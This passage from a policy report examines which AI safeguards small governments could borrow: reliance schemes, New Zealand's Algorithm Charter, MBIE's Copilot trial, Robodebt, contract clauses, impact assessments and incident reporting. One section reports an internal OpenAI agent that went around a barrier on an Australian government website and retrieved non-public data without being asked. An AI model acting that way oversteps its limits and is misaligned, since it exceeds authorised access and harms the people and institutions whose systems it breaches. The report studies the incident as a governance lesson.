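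Caribbean countries combine reliance with pooling. A unit at the regional public health agency checks that a medicine is the same one that a trusted regulator approved, reviews a shortened file and makes a recommendation. Each government then decides whether to allow it. The same method could work for AI, but several things would have to exist first:

- **An assessment to rely on.** Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a benefits system checks its own compliance. No regulator approves the system before sale, so there is no official assessment for a small state to use.
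- **Access to the details.** A certificate is not enough. The relying state needs to know what the assessor tested, what failed and which uses the assessment covered.
- **Proof that the product is the same.** A pill has a fixed formula, but a supplier can update a model overnight or configure it differently for each customer. The state needs version numbers and advance notice of changes.
- **A check on local conditions.** Medicines regulators may ask whether a drug stays stable in tropical heat. A benefits agency would have to ask whether a model works on seasonal earnings, local languages and its own eligibility rules.
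- **Warnings after approval.** The first assessor must tell relying states about serious faults, and somebody in each state must have the power to suspend the system.

Singapore's accreditation scheme supplies a small part of this, since it vets testing firms. It does not approve the products they test.

The local check will usually matter more for AI than for medicines. A drug tends to work much the same way in Bridgetown as in Brussels, but a model that predicts which claims are valid can fail where people earn their living differently. Reliance is therefore more promising for checking a product's security and basic reliability than for checking its fairness to local claimants.

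### Can small governments move faster?

Deasey-Weinstein, in *When the framework doesn't fit*, argues that small jurisdictions have an overlooked advantage in speed. The Cayman Islands can get every relevant decision-maker into one room, then try an approach and revise it within months. Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI work of the territory's digital taskforce, so this is an insider's view. The argument has some support from Europe, where the smaller EU members were more likely than the larger ones to have appointed their AI authorities by June 2026.

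The taskforce's timetable was short. The Cayman Islands Government's *NCFC’s Digital Transformation Strategy Task Force launches national survey* (2026) invited the public, businesses and civil servants to respond between 5 and 17 May, and the taskforce was due to submit its AI recommendations by the end of that month. That left about two weeks to study the answers. A taskforce of nine can agree on a text quickly, but a short timetable gives others less chance to find mistakes in the text.

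Putting rules into practice has taken longer. Barbados took about two years to bring its data protection law into force, and Jamaica took more than three. St Vincent's privacy law is still not in force after 23 years. Some of these laws are much larger projects than an internal AI policy, but a privacy regulator needs many of the same scarce skills. Shareef says the data protection authorities of many small island states have between one and five technical staff.

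UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0* (2026) named weak coordination and gaps in the capacity to carry out plans among the main limits on digital progress in small island states. The coordination finding casts some doubt on the claim that small governments coordinate easily because they have so few officials. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) examined 20 African countries and found that more than half had published or drafted AI strategies, but only a fraction had backed them with budgets, laws or monitoring. Many of those countries are large, so small populations cannot explain the whole gap between strategy and implementation.

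Because the territory is short of staff, under Deasey-Weinstein's plan it would train its financial regulator and ombudsman to deal with AI instead of setting up a new regulator. Deasey-Weinstein also consults contacts in Singapore, Malta, the Isle of Man and the United Kingdom to learn what has worked elsewhere, which takes few resources. But if only one person has those contacts, the government could lose them when that person changes jobs.

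Small governments can probably make some decisions faster than large ones. A minister who learns that a tool is ranking valid claims too low might have it switched off the same afternoon. But somebody still has to read enough of the low-ranked claims to notice the problem.

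## Do these safeguards lower the risk from government use of AI?

Some of these safeguards probably lower the risk, but almost nobody has measured by how much. A direct test would compare the same kind of AI system with and without a safeguard and count the people harmed in each case. Most studies check compliance instead, for instance whether agencies have published the documents they promised. Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, note the lack of evidence or experiments on whether AI ethics policies work. Their own study, based on interviews with 15 American policy experts, does not fill that gap, but it found that even these experts had limited knowledge of the main frameworks and regulations.

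### What good evidence would look like

The benefits agency that ranks claims with a foreign company's model could test at least one safeguard properly. Suppose it wants to know whether a second reading by a caseworker is worth the time. It could split its claims at random, give one half a second reading, and later have somebody outside the agency check both halves for claims that waited too long without good reason. The result would be:

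effect of the safeguard = share wrongly delayed without it − share wrongly delayed with it

If the second reading cut wrongful delays from 10% of claims to 7%, the agency would need about 1,350 claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is about 2,700 claims in total, most of its backlog of 3,000. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 4,600 in total, which is more than the backlog holds. A small state might have to run the test for years, or share it with neighbours that use the same tool.

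Impact assessments are harder to test, because an agency writes one for a whole system and cannot apply it to only half the claimants. Researchers would need many agencies with similar systems to compare. The EU's timetable may eventually allow a rough comparison. Public bodies that launch a high-risk system just before December 2027 can avoid most of the duties until 2030, while those that launch just after cannot. But agencies choose their launch dates, and the ones that hurry to beat the deadline may be less careful in other ways.

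Complaints are a poor measure of harm. An agency that tells claimants about the ranking and gives them somewhere to object will receive more complaints than one that keeps quiet, even if it treats people better. Measuring harm requires checking a sample of actual cases, which takes staff and access to files. This may be why researchers usually count documents instead.

### Five years of the Algorithm Charter

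New Zealand's voluntary Algorithm Charter has had more scrutiny than most non-binding guidance. The main study is data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). The consultancy Taylor Fry conducted it by interviewing 25 agencies and experts, sending questionnaires to others and examining documents. By then the charter had 27 signatories, including more than half of government departments. The terms of reference excluded outcomes and value for money, so Taylor Fry was not asked to assess whether the charter had prevented harm.

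The consultants did find changes in behaviour. Most signatories had acted at least partly because of the charter, for example by listing their algorithms, rating them for risk or setting up an ethics committee. Some had begun to ask suppliers harder questions about how their models reached results. But several other data ethics frameworks had appeared at about the same time, so the consultants could not always tell which changes would have happened anyway. Most agencies were still far from full compliance.

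Some agencies were unsure what counted as an algorithm, and not all agencies had anyone who could measure bias. RNZ (2022) reported that some did not know whether their algorithms were biased, and that people had little way to challenge the decisions. Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* points out that the government had also created no authority to monitor signatories.

The consultants suggested considering an oversight body and a yearly public register. Some of the experts they interviewed also wanted non-binding audits, like Archives New Zealand's audits of agencies' record-keeping every five years. The official response on data.govt.nz started with better guidance and left all three ideas as possible later work. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews governments' promises to be more open, rated the potential results of the government's follow-up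 commitment as modest.

A more recent check found little to change that view. It appears in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, part of a white paper by Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, in *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*. They sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and looked for public evidence of progress:

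- Two groups were complete: a toolkit for assessing algorithms, and a network where agencies could share experience.
- Two had advanced, mainly through the work of people outside the bodies in charge of the charter.
- Three showed no visible progress, although the government has promised a central AI register by 2027.

The toolkit came out in December 2023 and includes an impact assessment. Two years later, Bocacao and colleagues could not find a published assessment from any agency. Agencies that introduced AI tools had assessed only the effects on privacy. A privacy assessment would probably not reveal that a ranking put fishing crews last. In December 2025 the researchers also searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm". Only the Ministry of Justice had published a list of algorithms covering the whole agency.

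A word search can miss documents, and agencies sometimes release assessments on request. Knott and Lensen both want New Zealand to have an AI office, so they are not neutral about the charter. Still, anyone can repeat the search, and an agency could refute the result by publishing an assessment. The result shows that agencies made the charter's promises of openness and mostly did not keep them in public, but it does not measure how well agencies treat people.

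### Does compulsory paperwork work better?

Canada is a useful comparison because its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. They must answer a questionnaire that scores a system's likely impact, follow stricter rules for higher scores, and publish the assessment. Bocacao and colleagues note that Canada had reviewed the directive four times, twice since ChatGPT appeared, while New Zealand had announced no review of its toolkit.

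Canada has also been inconsistent in publishing assessments. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools that the federal government was using or had tried, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The gap overstates the number of breaches, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions about people and exempts many older ones. But a Canadian who wanted to know how a particular tool worked would usually have found no published assessment of it.

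Since early 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, explaining what each tool does, what data it uses and what role people play. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the government's website in January 2025. Australian federal agencies have a similar duty to publish statements about AI. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research showing that many were failing to meet it, and reports that the government had scrapped an advisory body meant to help them.

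Binding rules probably lead agencies to publish more documents, since Canada has published some assessments and New Zealand apparently has none. The comparison is crude because Canada also has a much larger government. Even a complete set of documents would contain mostly what agencies wrote about themselves. A department can describe its test for bias accurately and in detail without anyone learning how many people its system wrongly turned down.

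Any count of AI systems also depends on what officials call AI, and Estonia's auditors have complained that people use the term loosely. If one ministry counts its automated forms as AI and another leaves out an old statistical model, the first will seem to use far more AI. It will also seem to comply far less, unless it writes many more assessments.

### The policy MBIE dropped

New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, wrote the country's light-touch AI strategy, and its management of its own AI use shows in unusual detail how that approach can work inside an agency. The main account is Pennington's (2026) RNZ report, *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, which is based on papers the ministry released under the Official Information Act.

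MBIE turned on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in May 2025. The Public Service Association, the main public sector union, says it got a day's notice. At about the same time, MBIE's new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, drafted it, and consultation ran from December until late January, over the summer holidays.

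Staff and the union made almost 90 submissions. They asked how the ministry would assess risks and approve uses of AI, and what training staff would get. They also objected that the draft had not considered Māori control over Māori data or the government's obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi. An internal memo called the submissions useful.

In March 2026 MBIE stopped work on the policy, saying it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. It did not tell the staff who had commented, and in December the union said it had heard nothing since making its submission. The public found out only when the ministry released the papers, which took more than 100 working days, five times as long as it should have.

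MBIE had already given its staff guidance on Copilot Chat, based on its policy for acceptable use of IT, according to a letter from the ministry about how it prepared the national strategy. The papers as reported do not show that these rules answered the specific questions about risk and approval raised in the submissions, although a ministry could reasonably decide that one more policy would add little.

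In this case, the draft guidance was easy to abandon because it wasn't binding. The ministry needed no vote or outside approval, and it had no duty to explain itself to the people it had consulted. If the draft had been a legal requirement, dropping it would at least have taken a public decision.

### Seven people and twenty letters

In the same month, MBIE tested Copilot on ministerial correspondence, the replies that officials draft for ministers to send to the public. Researchers from Victoria University of Wellington designed the trial with the ministry, and Templer and Jackson's *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* presents the scores.

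The team first tested three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases and picked the best. Seven people with different levels of experience then used it to draft replies to a simple, a moderate and a complex letter. Four of them could give Copilot supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents. The other three could not. Experts and managers marked each draft out of 30 for quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, fit with policy and completeness. One complex letter has no score, which leaves 20 drafts. These are the averages:

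| Letter | With supporting material | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Complex | 24.3 | 23.3 |

The supporting material made a large difference to simple letters and hardly any to complex ones, possibly because a simple letter has a settled answer that Copilot can take from the material instead of drafting without a source. Everyone who had the material produced simple and moderate replies that the assessors considered ready for sign-off. The team concluded that complex letters needed a person to guide the reply. In interviews, staff also said that Copilot was good at writing sympathetically and less good at writing refusals.

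The drafts also contained invented content. Pennington quotes the assessment report's term, "hallucination-by-generalisation", which suggests plausible general statements without any basis. Other drafts covered another minister's responsibilities, struck the wrong tone or left blanks. The team thought better instructions and clearer guidance could fix these faults.

The most worrying result is that most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits at the review stage. The assessment report warned that this increased the risk of invented content or a drift from policy. It is not clear who these staff were. Experts and managers marked the drafts separately, and Templer and Jackson note that people in every group made too little use of follow-up instructions to Copilot. So the staff who accepted first drafts may have been the seven drafters checking their own work, rather than the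 officials who approve a letter before it leaves the ministry.

If only the drafters were careless, a later reviewer could still catch the mistake. The assessment report describes the ministry's existing review as robust, but the trial did not test that claim. The ministry could test it with little effort by planting known errors in a batch of drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

The team proposed that non-experts draft the replies with Copilot and send them to a subject expert for sign-off, with significantly fewer people involved overall. This would rely more on the final check. As an invented example, suppose Copilot puts 100 false statements into a year's letters. If drafters catch 20 of them and the final reviewers catch 80% of the rest, 16 reach the public. If the reviewers have more letters to read and their catch rate falls to 60%, 32 reach the public, even though Copilot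 is no worse.

The team recommended some sensible precautions, including a compulsory checklist for human review and a six-month wait before new staff use AI for this work, so that they learn to do the work themselves. It also recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within one to two years and considering it for briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers. MBIE told RNZ that the recommendations were not its own and did not say whether it had accepted them. However, it is extending Copilot drafting to other areas and had scheduled tests of AI agents on ministerial letters from November 2026.

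The government plans to cut about 8,700 public sector jobs. Its officials urged ministers to use AI much more aggressively to make the savings possible, according to RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026). The cuts could remove some of the experienced people the review depends on.

One trial with seven people is too small to show how often Copilot invents things. It also cannot show whether the letters were worse than officials' own, because nobody marked replies written without AI, and tired officials make mistakes too. The claim that Copilot made drafting four to ten times faster is anecdotal. The team also concluded that experience with AI predicted good drafts better than writing skill did, but seven people divided among four levels of experience are weak evidence for that. The trial does not show that dropping the policy caused any of the errors, or that any error harmed a member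 of the public.

There is reason to doubt human review of AI output, a safeguard that nearly every framework recommends. An agency can infer very little about its risk from having such a rule until somebody measures what the reviewers catch.

### Staff who go around the rules

New Zealand's police broke existing AI safeguards several times in 2024 and 2025 while using generative AI in investigations, according to official documents described in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (Pennington, 2026). Officers used unapproved workarounds because AI translated suspects' phone and online messages much faster than the usual method. Officials wanted tighter controls to protect privacy and evidence.

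The officers apparently had a problem that the approved tools did not solve, so a stricter policy alone might only have led to more workarounds. A secure translation tool might have protected privacy better.

Something similar can happen even when nobody has deliberately introduced an AI system. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament that an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang had used an AI-generated script to send emails. The script exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, AsiaOne reports. An impact assessment that starts when an agency buys a system would miss this kind of use, as would most registers.

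### Two scandals under binding law

Guidance is easy to drop or ignore, but legislation may not prevent failures either. Two of the worst known failures of automated government happened in countries with plenty of binding law, strong courts and far more officials than any small state.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the years up to 2019. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. A parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. Much of this harm came from aggressive fraud investigations and a harsh reading of benefits law, so a perfectly fair model would have prevented only part of it.

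Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simpler. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have earned that much in every fortnight on benefits and to owe money. The government expected people to disprove such debts with payslips that could be several years old. A court later found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

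Robodebt used arithmetic that people had written into the system, so it would probably fall outside the EU's definition of AI. A government that had copied the EU's AI Act could still run a scheme like it. The laws that did apply were already in force. Dutch law banned discrimination and restricted the use of personal data, and Australian social security law did not allow officials to invent a fortnightly income by averaging. Each country also had several people and institutions that could have stopped the scheme early:

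| Check | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice inside government | An adviser recommended compensating a group of parents in 2017, but managers set the advice aside | Department lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead |
| Review by a caseworker | Officials knew an application had a high risk score but not why | The scheme removed most of it |
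| Ombudsman | Recommended compensation in August 2017, but most parents waited years | Criticised how the scheme worked in April 2017 but did not find it unlawful |
| Tribunals and courts | The highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019 | A tribunal member rejected averaged debts from March 2017, but the government carried on |
| What finally worked | Pressure from parents, journalists and members of parliament, a change of mind by the court, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 | A Federal Court case in November 2019, a class action, and a royal commission that reported in 2023 |

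The Dutch court is the most troubling example, because an independent court is the strongest check most citizens can hope for. It had ruled that the law required full repayment, then reversed itself in 2019 even though parliament had not changed the law. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, but only in 2020, and it issued a fine in 2021, long after the damage was done.

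In Australia, the tribunal got the law right, but its ruling settled only one person's debt. The government did not change the scheme, and it did not appeal, which could have produced a public precedent. The royal commission later found that departments had tried to mislead the ombudsman's investigation. Deanna Amato, a claimant with free help from a legal aid service, brought a Federal Court case that the government could not avoid, and only then did it concede that her debt was unlawful.

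Existing law provided a remedy in both countries but did not prevent the harm. More than two years passed between the first outside warnings in 2017 and the court decisions of late 2019, and during that time both governments kept collecting money they had no right to. New Zealand's ministers are correct that general law can apply to harm from AI. Whether it is applied in time depends on who can bring a case and whether anyone can suspend a system while the case is decided.

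Neither scandal shows that binding rules are useless. People study these cases because they went badly wrong, while a scheme that a lawyer quietly stopped doesn't lead to an inquiry report. A country with no such scandal does not necessarily have safer systems either. Journalists, legal aid lawyers and inquiries with the power to demand documents exposed the Dutch and Australian failures. In a state with one newspaper and no legal aid, the same errors might never become public.

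MBIE's trial involved no harm on anything like this scale, but in all three cases people inside the government raised doubts that managers could set aside without having to answer.

### Flaws that arrive with the model

Some risks would remain even if every agency followed every rule, because an agency cannot retrain a model it buys. If several agencies build on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, and comparing results would only persuade them that their answers were correct.

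The Victoria University team suggested that, in the long run, MBIE could test an openly available model on its own computers and adapt it to the ministry's work. That would protect the ministry from sudden changes by a supplier, but the model could still produce false information.

### An attack by somebody else's agent

The break-in at an Australian government system in June 2026 shows a danger that rules on agencies' use of AI do not address. No Australian agency had bought or deployed the AI agent involved. It was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task, researching medical spending, sounds harmless.

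Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from papers that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the data was totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Ministers said the data was not particularly sensitive, and they were more worried that the agent had gone around a barrier without being asked.

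An impact assessment or an algorithm register would not have helped here, because both cover the AI that a government itself uses. The relevant protection was ordinary computer security, which neither stopped nor detected the agent. The government learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it. Singapore has said that none of its agencies had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised agent. That is weak evidence of safety, because Australia could have said the same for nearly three months after the break-in.

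The dates show how much of the delay was in Australian hands:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in (the prime minister first gave the date as 18 July) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
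| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in, and the news took another nine days to reach the top of the government. If Services Australia had read the email and called the prime minister the morning it arrived, the delay would have been 83 days instead of 92.

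The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and did not recognise early enough that an attack nobody intended raised wider questions. It predicts more such incidents.

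In principle, any government can adopt part of the remedy. PM&C recommends replacing old technology, taking systems off the public internet where possible and moving data to secure central stores. These measures also help against human attackers, and they don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. But they cost money, and governments with little money often have old systems.

The rest depends on the companies. The review asks the government to consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a fixed time, and to encourage leading AI firms to set up research and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more influence over them. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 recommendations in November, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that it also proposed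 a new regulator. Legislation could follow in 2027.

Australia waited 12 weeks for an email to a public inbox, even though it has about 27 million people and its prime minister could speak to OpenAI's chief executive directly. A country of 400,000 could pass the same reporting law but would have little power to make a foreign developer obey it. It would benefit if Australia or the EU required developers to report every incident to the affected government, in any country. If the law covered only their own governments, the small state would still depend on the developer choosing to write and on someone at home reading the message.

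## Which safeguards should a small state import first, and when should it wait?

A ministry with one or two people working on AI cannot import every safeguard at once. It should start with protections that a minister or a contract can impose and that become harder to get later. For the benefits agency with twelve caseworkers, these are a test using its own benefit claims and a set of contract terms, and it has to settle both before it signs. Certificates and new laws for private companies can usually wait.

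### Contract clauses

The fullest free text for a government buying AI is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not state the Commission's official position. A buyer attaches the clauses to its own contract, and they turn many of the AI Act's duties into promises by the supplier. An agency outside the EU can therefore get by agreement what it has no legal power to demand. Among other things, the supplier must:

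- test the system before delivery against measures and pass marks fixed in advance, and do so in the agency's own setting if asked
- take account of the place and circumstances in which the agency will use the system when choosing data
- document how accurate the system is for particular groups
- keep logs, and hand them over when the contract ends
- let staff override or stop the system
- correct any breach of the clauses and tell the agency about it
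- cooperate with an audit once a year, or after a substantial change.

The clause on data would let the agency ask whether anyone had considered fishing crews. A buyer can also apply the clauses to software that isn't AI under the EU's definition, so they could cover simple arithmetic like that behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Some of the parts most useful to claimants are optional, including the supplier's duties to help explain individual decisions, to cooperate with an assessment of effects on people's rights, and to let the agency publish details in a register. A hurried buyer might delete all three. The agency also has to pay the auditor for any audit, and it owes the supplier a reasonable fee for its time unless the audit finds a breach.

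The EU model clauses for AI procurement do little to protect a buyer who leaves the annexes blank. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article that relies on it "an empty shell". Skilled buyers could complete the annexes but hardly need the model, while weak buyers will probably accept whatever the supplier proposes and believe they are protected. This objection is serious for small ministries because nearly all of them are weak buyers.

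The problem is less serious if the agency fills in one line of the clauses well. That line could require the tool to place at least 90% of valid claims from each main group above the cut-off, measured on the agency's own past claims. Writing it requires knowledge of the claimants more than knowledge of AI. The agency also needs a contract lawyer for a few days, because the clauses leave payment, liability and the governing law to the rest of the contract. If the supplier is abroad, the choice of law and courts may determine whether the agency can enforce any of the supplier's promises.

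The European Commission page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter set of clauses for lower-risk systems. Sanchez-Graells found that the first edition of this lighter set had no default text on audits or corrective action, so a buyer who started with it could miss both.

### Testing before use

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to plan how to test a system's data and model for unintended bias before launch, and then monitor its results. The government issued the directive under its own authority over departments, without an AI statute. The directive sets no pass mark for the tests, so a ministry that copied it would still have to choose one.

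At the benefits agency, one person could compare error rates between groups in a spreadsheet, without Singapore's AI Verify software. The agency would also need a manager willing to refuse delivery, who may be hard to find if the minister has already announced the project.

A test loses its value when the supplier runs it on its own data, when officials set the pass mark after seeing the score, or when nobody repeats it after an update. The agency can guard against all three cheaply by writing the pass mark into the contract, keeping a few hundred past claims that the supplier never sees, and rerunning the tool on them whenever the supplier changes the model.

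### Impact assessments

The obvious questionnaire to borrow is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what a department is doing to reduce it. An open licence lets any government reuse them. A department answers the questions when it begins designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final results.

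The risk answers add up to a maximum of 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum puts the system in one of four levels. Above 50%, a person must make the final decision. At the top level, the Treasury Board must approve the system.

Suppose the ranking tool scores 90 points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. The instructions tell anyone who doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the agency knows less about it. An agency that bought its model abroad may not know how the supplier trained it. If unknown answers lowered the score by ten points, the tool would fall to 47% and drop to level II, where software may decide alone.

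Reassuring answers can have a similar effect. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk gets 15% off its risk score, which would cut the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%. A small state that borrows the questionnaire should give unknown answers the highest score instead. It could also keep level III's rule on human decisions regardless of the discount.

The full process needs more people than most small agencies have. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the system's design, and departments must also consult their lawyers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts must review systems at level II and above. After a significant modification, a department must update the assessment and may have to revise its privacy, security and legal reviews, according to the government's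 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

An agency with twelve caseworkers would do better with an assessment of ten questions that it answers properly. The questions should cover who the tool might disadvantage, how the agency would notice, and what result would make it abandon the tool. The assessment is only a formality if no answer could stop the project.

### Why registers come before rights of redress

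A register is the cheapest safeguard on the list. An official can ask each agency which AI systems it uses and publish the answers, which takes little technical skill. But agencies need a common definition of what to include, and somebody must chase them for updates. Otherwise the register will soon list systems the government has replaced and omit those it has bought since.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain why governments so often start there. The researchers interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI and examined 49 documents from 19 American states. They recorded whether each rule was in force and whether it gave the affected person a right or only imposed a duty on an agency.

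By September 2026, North Carolina's agencies had to inventory and monitor their AI systems and notify people whom a system might affect. But the document that required notification expressly created no enforceable right, and giving people ways to challenge or correct a result was still only a recommendation. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance", because the state could see its systems before the people affected could do anything about them.

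Inventories came before appeals mainly because the executive could order agencies to make lists, but only the legislature could let people sue or give a regulator the power to enforce a right. Two bills with enforcement provisions had been in committee since 2025. Staffing also mattered, because an existing office could compile an inventory as part of its normal reporting, whereas a complaints process needed new staff with the authority to change decisions. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one council member said. Ministers can also show people a list immediately, while an appeals process is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

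The detailed finding covers one state. The other 18 states each contributed a single report, and the researchers did not interview residents. In many small states, ministers control a majority in parliament, so a bill might pass more easily than in North Carolina, but the shortage of staff is likely to be worse.

Gaikwad and colleagues also warn that lists and published plans could win trust before people have any protection, and that legislators might then treat AI as already governed. They have not shown that this happens. A ministry can reduce the risk by designing its register around their four questions: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who can correct the result. For the ranking tool, an entry might read:

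- **Affected:** people claiming income support, especially those with irregular earnings.
- **Harm tracked:** valid claims still unread after 30 days.
- **Complaints:** the agency's complaints officer.
- **Correction:** the head of benefits, who can move a claim or suspend the tool.

If the agency leaves the last two lines blank, anybody who reads the register can see what is missing.

### Rights of appeal

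A government can often extend an appeal system it already has to cover decisions made with AI. Gaikwad and colleagues note that applicants for public assistance in North Carolina can go to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then the courts. Applicants have little reason to question software they don't know about, so the government also has to tell them when it uses it.

Canada's directive has usable wording for both. Above the lowest impact level, departments must tell people in plain language that an automated system will help decide their case. At the higher levels, they must give a meaningful explanation whenever they refuse someone a benefit. They must also tell people how to challenge the decision.

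The agency needs a reviewer who can overrule the software and who did not handle the original claim. Such a reviewer is hard to find among twelve caseworkers, so a neighbouring agency or the ombudsman might have to lend one. The reviewer also needs information from the supplier, so the optional clause on explanations matters.

Appeals become less effective when reviewers only check that the software produced the result on file. The agency can look for this by counting how often reviewers change a result, as Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends, and by having a second person reread a sample of cases.

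### Management standards

The two best-known management documents describe how to run an organisation that uses AI, but neither specifies how many errors a benefits agency should accept.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is free, voluntary and meant for organisations of any size. It has four functions. Under "govern", the agency would decide who answers for the ranking tool. Under "map", it would describe how caseworkers use the tool and whom it affects. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" means acting on the results. A supplement on generative AI, dated July 2024 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, suggests actions for systems that write text or make images.

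An official could use the four functions as headings for a two-page plan. A larger programme might spend its time on "govern", which produces policies and committees, and never reach "measure". The agency could still say it was following the framework, because the framework has no minimum requirements.

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001*, the standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including in government decisions, and small organisations can adapt it. *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?*, from the vendor ISMS.online, estimates that certification in the UK costs £8,000–£15,000 for an organisation of up to 50 people, with three to five days of auditing. A remote state might also have to pay for an auditor's flights, and staff would have to write and maintain the records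 that the auditor examines.

An organisation can choose what its certificate covers. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, asks applicants in its *ISO/IEC 42001 RFQ form* how many AI systems are within that scope. A supplier could certify its chatbot but not its ranking software, and still put the certificate on the front of its bid. The agency gets more from asking suppliers for a certificate and checking its scope than from seeking one itself.

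### Incident reporting

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a new source text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

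A ministry could borrow those three steps but would need its own definition of an incident. The American document deals with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take and get around limits set by their operator. That definition would cover the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website, but not a tool that worked as designed and left valid claims at the bottom of the list.

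The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists them among the matters still to be clarified. A proposed North Carolina law would require developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but the legislature has not passed it.

Incident reporting requires at least a monitored address, a deputy for when the usual official is away, and a phone number for urgent cases. The EU's model clauses require suppliers to have procedures for reporting serious incidents but set no deadline, so the agency should add one to the contract. Reporting declines when nobody reads the inbox or when staff learn that they will be blamed for mistakes they report.

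### Prohibitions

A ban takes few staff to write, and the EU's list is the usual model for banning particular uses. A government can also forbid something without a statute. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, which in effect bans federal departments from fully automating those decisions.

Enforcing a ban takes more work, because somebody has to find out which AI systems agencies use. A ban also weakens as ministers grant exceptions, or as the officials required to make decisions start approving the system's output without reviewing it.

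### When a minister's instruction is enough

In most countries, ministers can do a good deal through instructions and contracts, although the limits depend on the constitution:

| Safeguard | What a minister or contract can impose | What usually needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Any lawful terms the supplier accepts | Minimum terms for bodies that ministers don't control |
| Pre-use testing | Tests by agencies and their suppliers | Tests by private companies of their own systems |
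| Impact assessment | Assessments by agencies | Assessments by private companies |
| Register | A list of the systems agencies use | Registration by companies and independent bodies |
| NIST or ISO standards | Use by agencies, or a requirement in tenders | Compulsory use across the economy |
| Incident reporting | Reports from agencies and their suppliers | Reports from developers that have no contract with the government |
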